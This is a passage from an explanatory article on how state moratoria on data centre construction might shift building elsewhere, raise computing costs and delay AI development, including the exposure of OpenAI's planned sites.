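Much of the blocked construction could move elsewhere, a effect known as leakage, because developers have many other places to build. Candidates who supported a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama. The day after the American elections, Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia, although Cleanview considers the timing a coincidence. An industry representative in Ohio told WVXU that he hoped new state rules would not drive companies to other states. Companies have an interest in threatening to leave, but if chips are scarcer than sites, a developer that loses one site can install the same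 chips at another. If sites with power are scarcer than chips, losing a site may delay the chips' installation.

Even a real shortage of computing power may not slow AI by the same amount. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in which AI progress depends on computing power, a developer whose computing always arrived a month late would also develop its AI models a month late. A temporary shortfall would delay them less. Developers can also choose what to cut. Suppose a company uses half of its computers for research and training and half to serve customers. If it has 6 per cent less capacity than it expected, it can protect all of its research by giving customers 12 per cent less. It would lose some revenue, but its next model could still arrive on time. Data centres also do a lot of ordinary cloud computing, so some of the lost capacity would not have gone to AI. And if a data centre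 opens late with newer chips that do more work for the same electricity, they make up for part of the delay.

However, a pause could cause more delay than the formula suggests if it blocked the few very large sites that developers need to train their most advanced models. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned data centres are in states whose new governors campaigned for a pause. OpenAI's New Mexico campus is mostly under construction, but the gas plants that would power it still need an air permit. But if only OpenAI fell behind, the most advanced AI would be delayed by no more than the lead OpenAI would otherwise have had over its rivals.

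Restrictions can also make computing more expensive. The National Law Review notes that fully approved data centres are becoming more valuable, and that owners of existing ones may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition. An AI developer that rents computing would then get less for the same money, even if no moratorium affected its own projects. A developer that already owned large data centres would gain an advantage over one that still had to build them.
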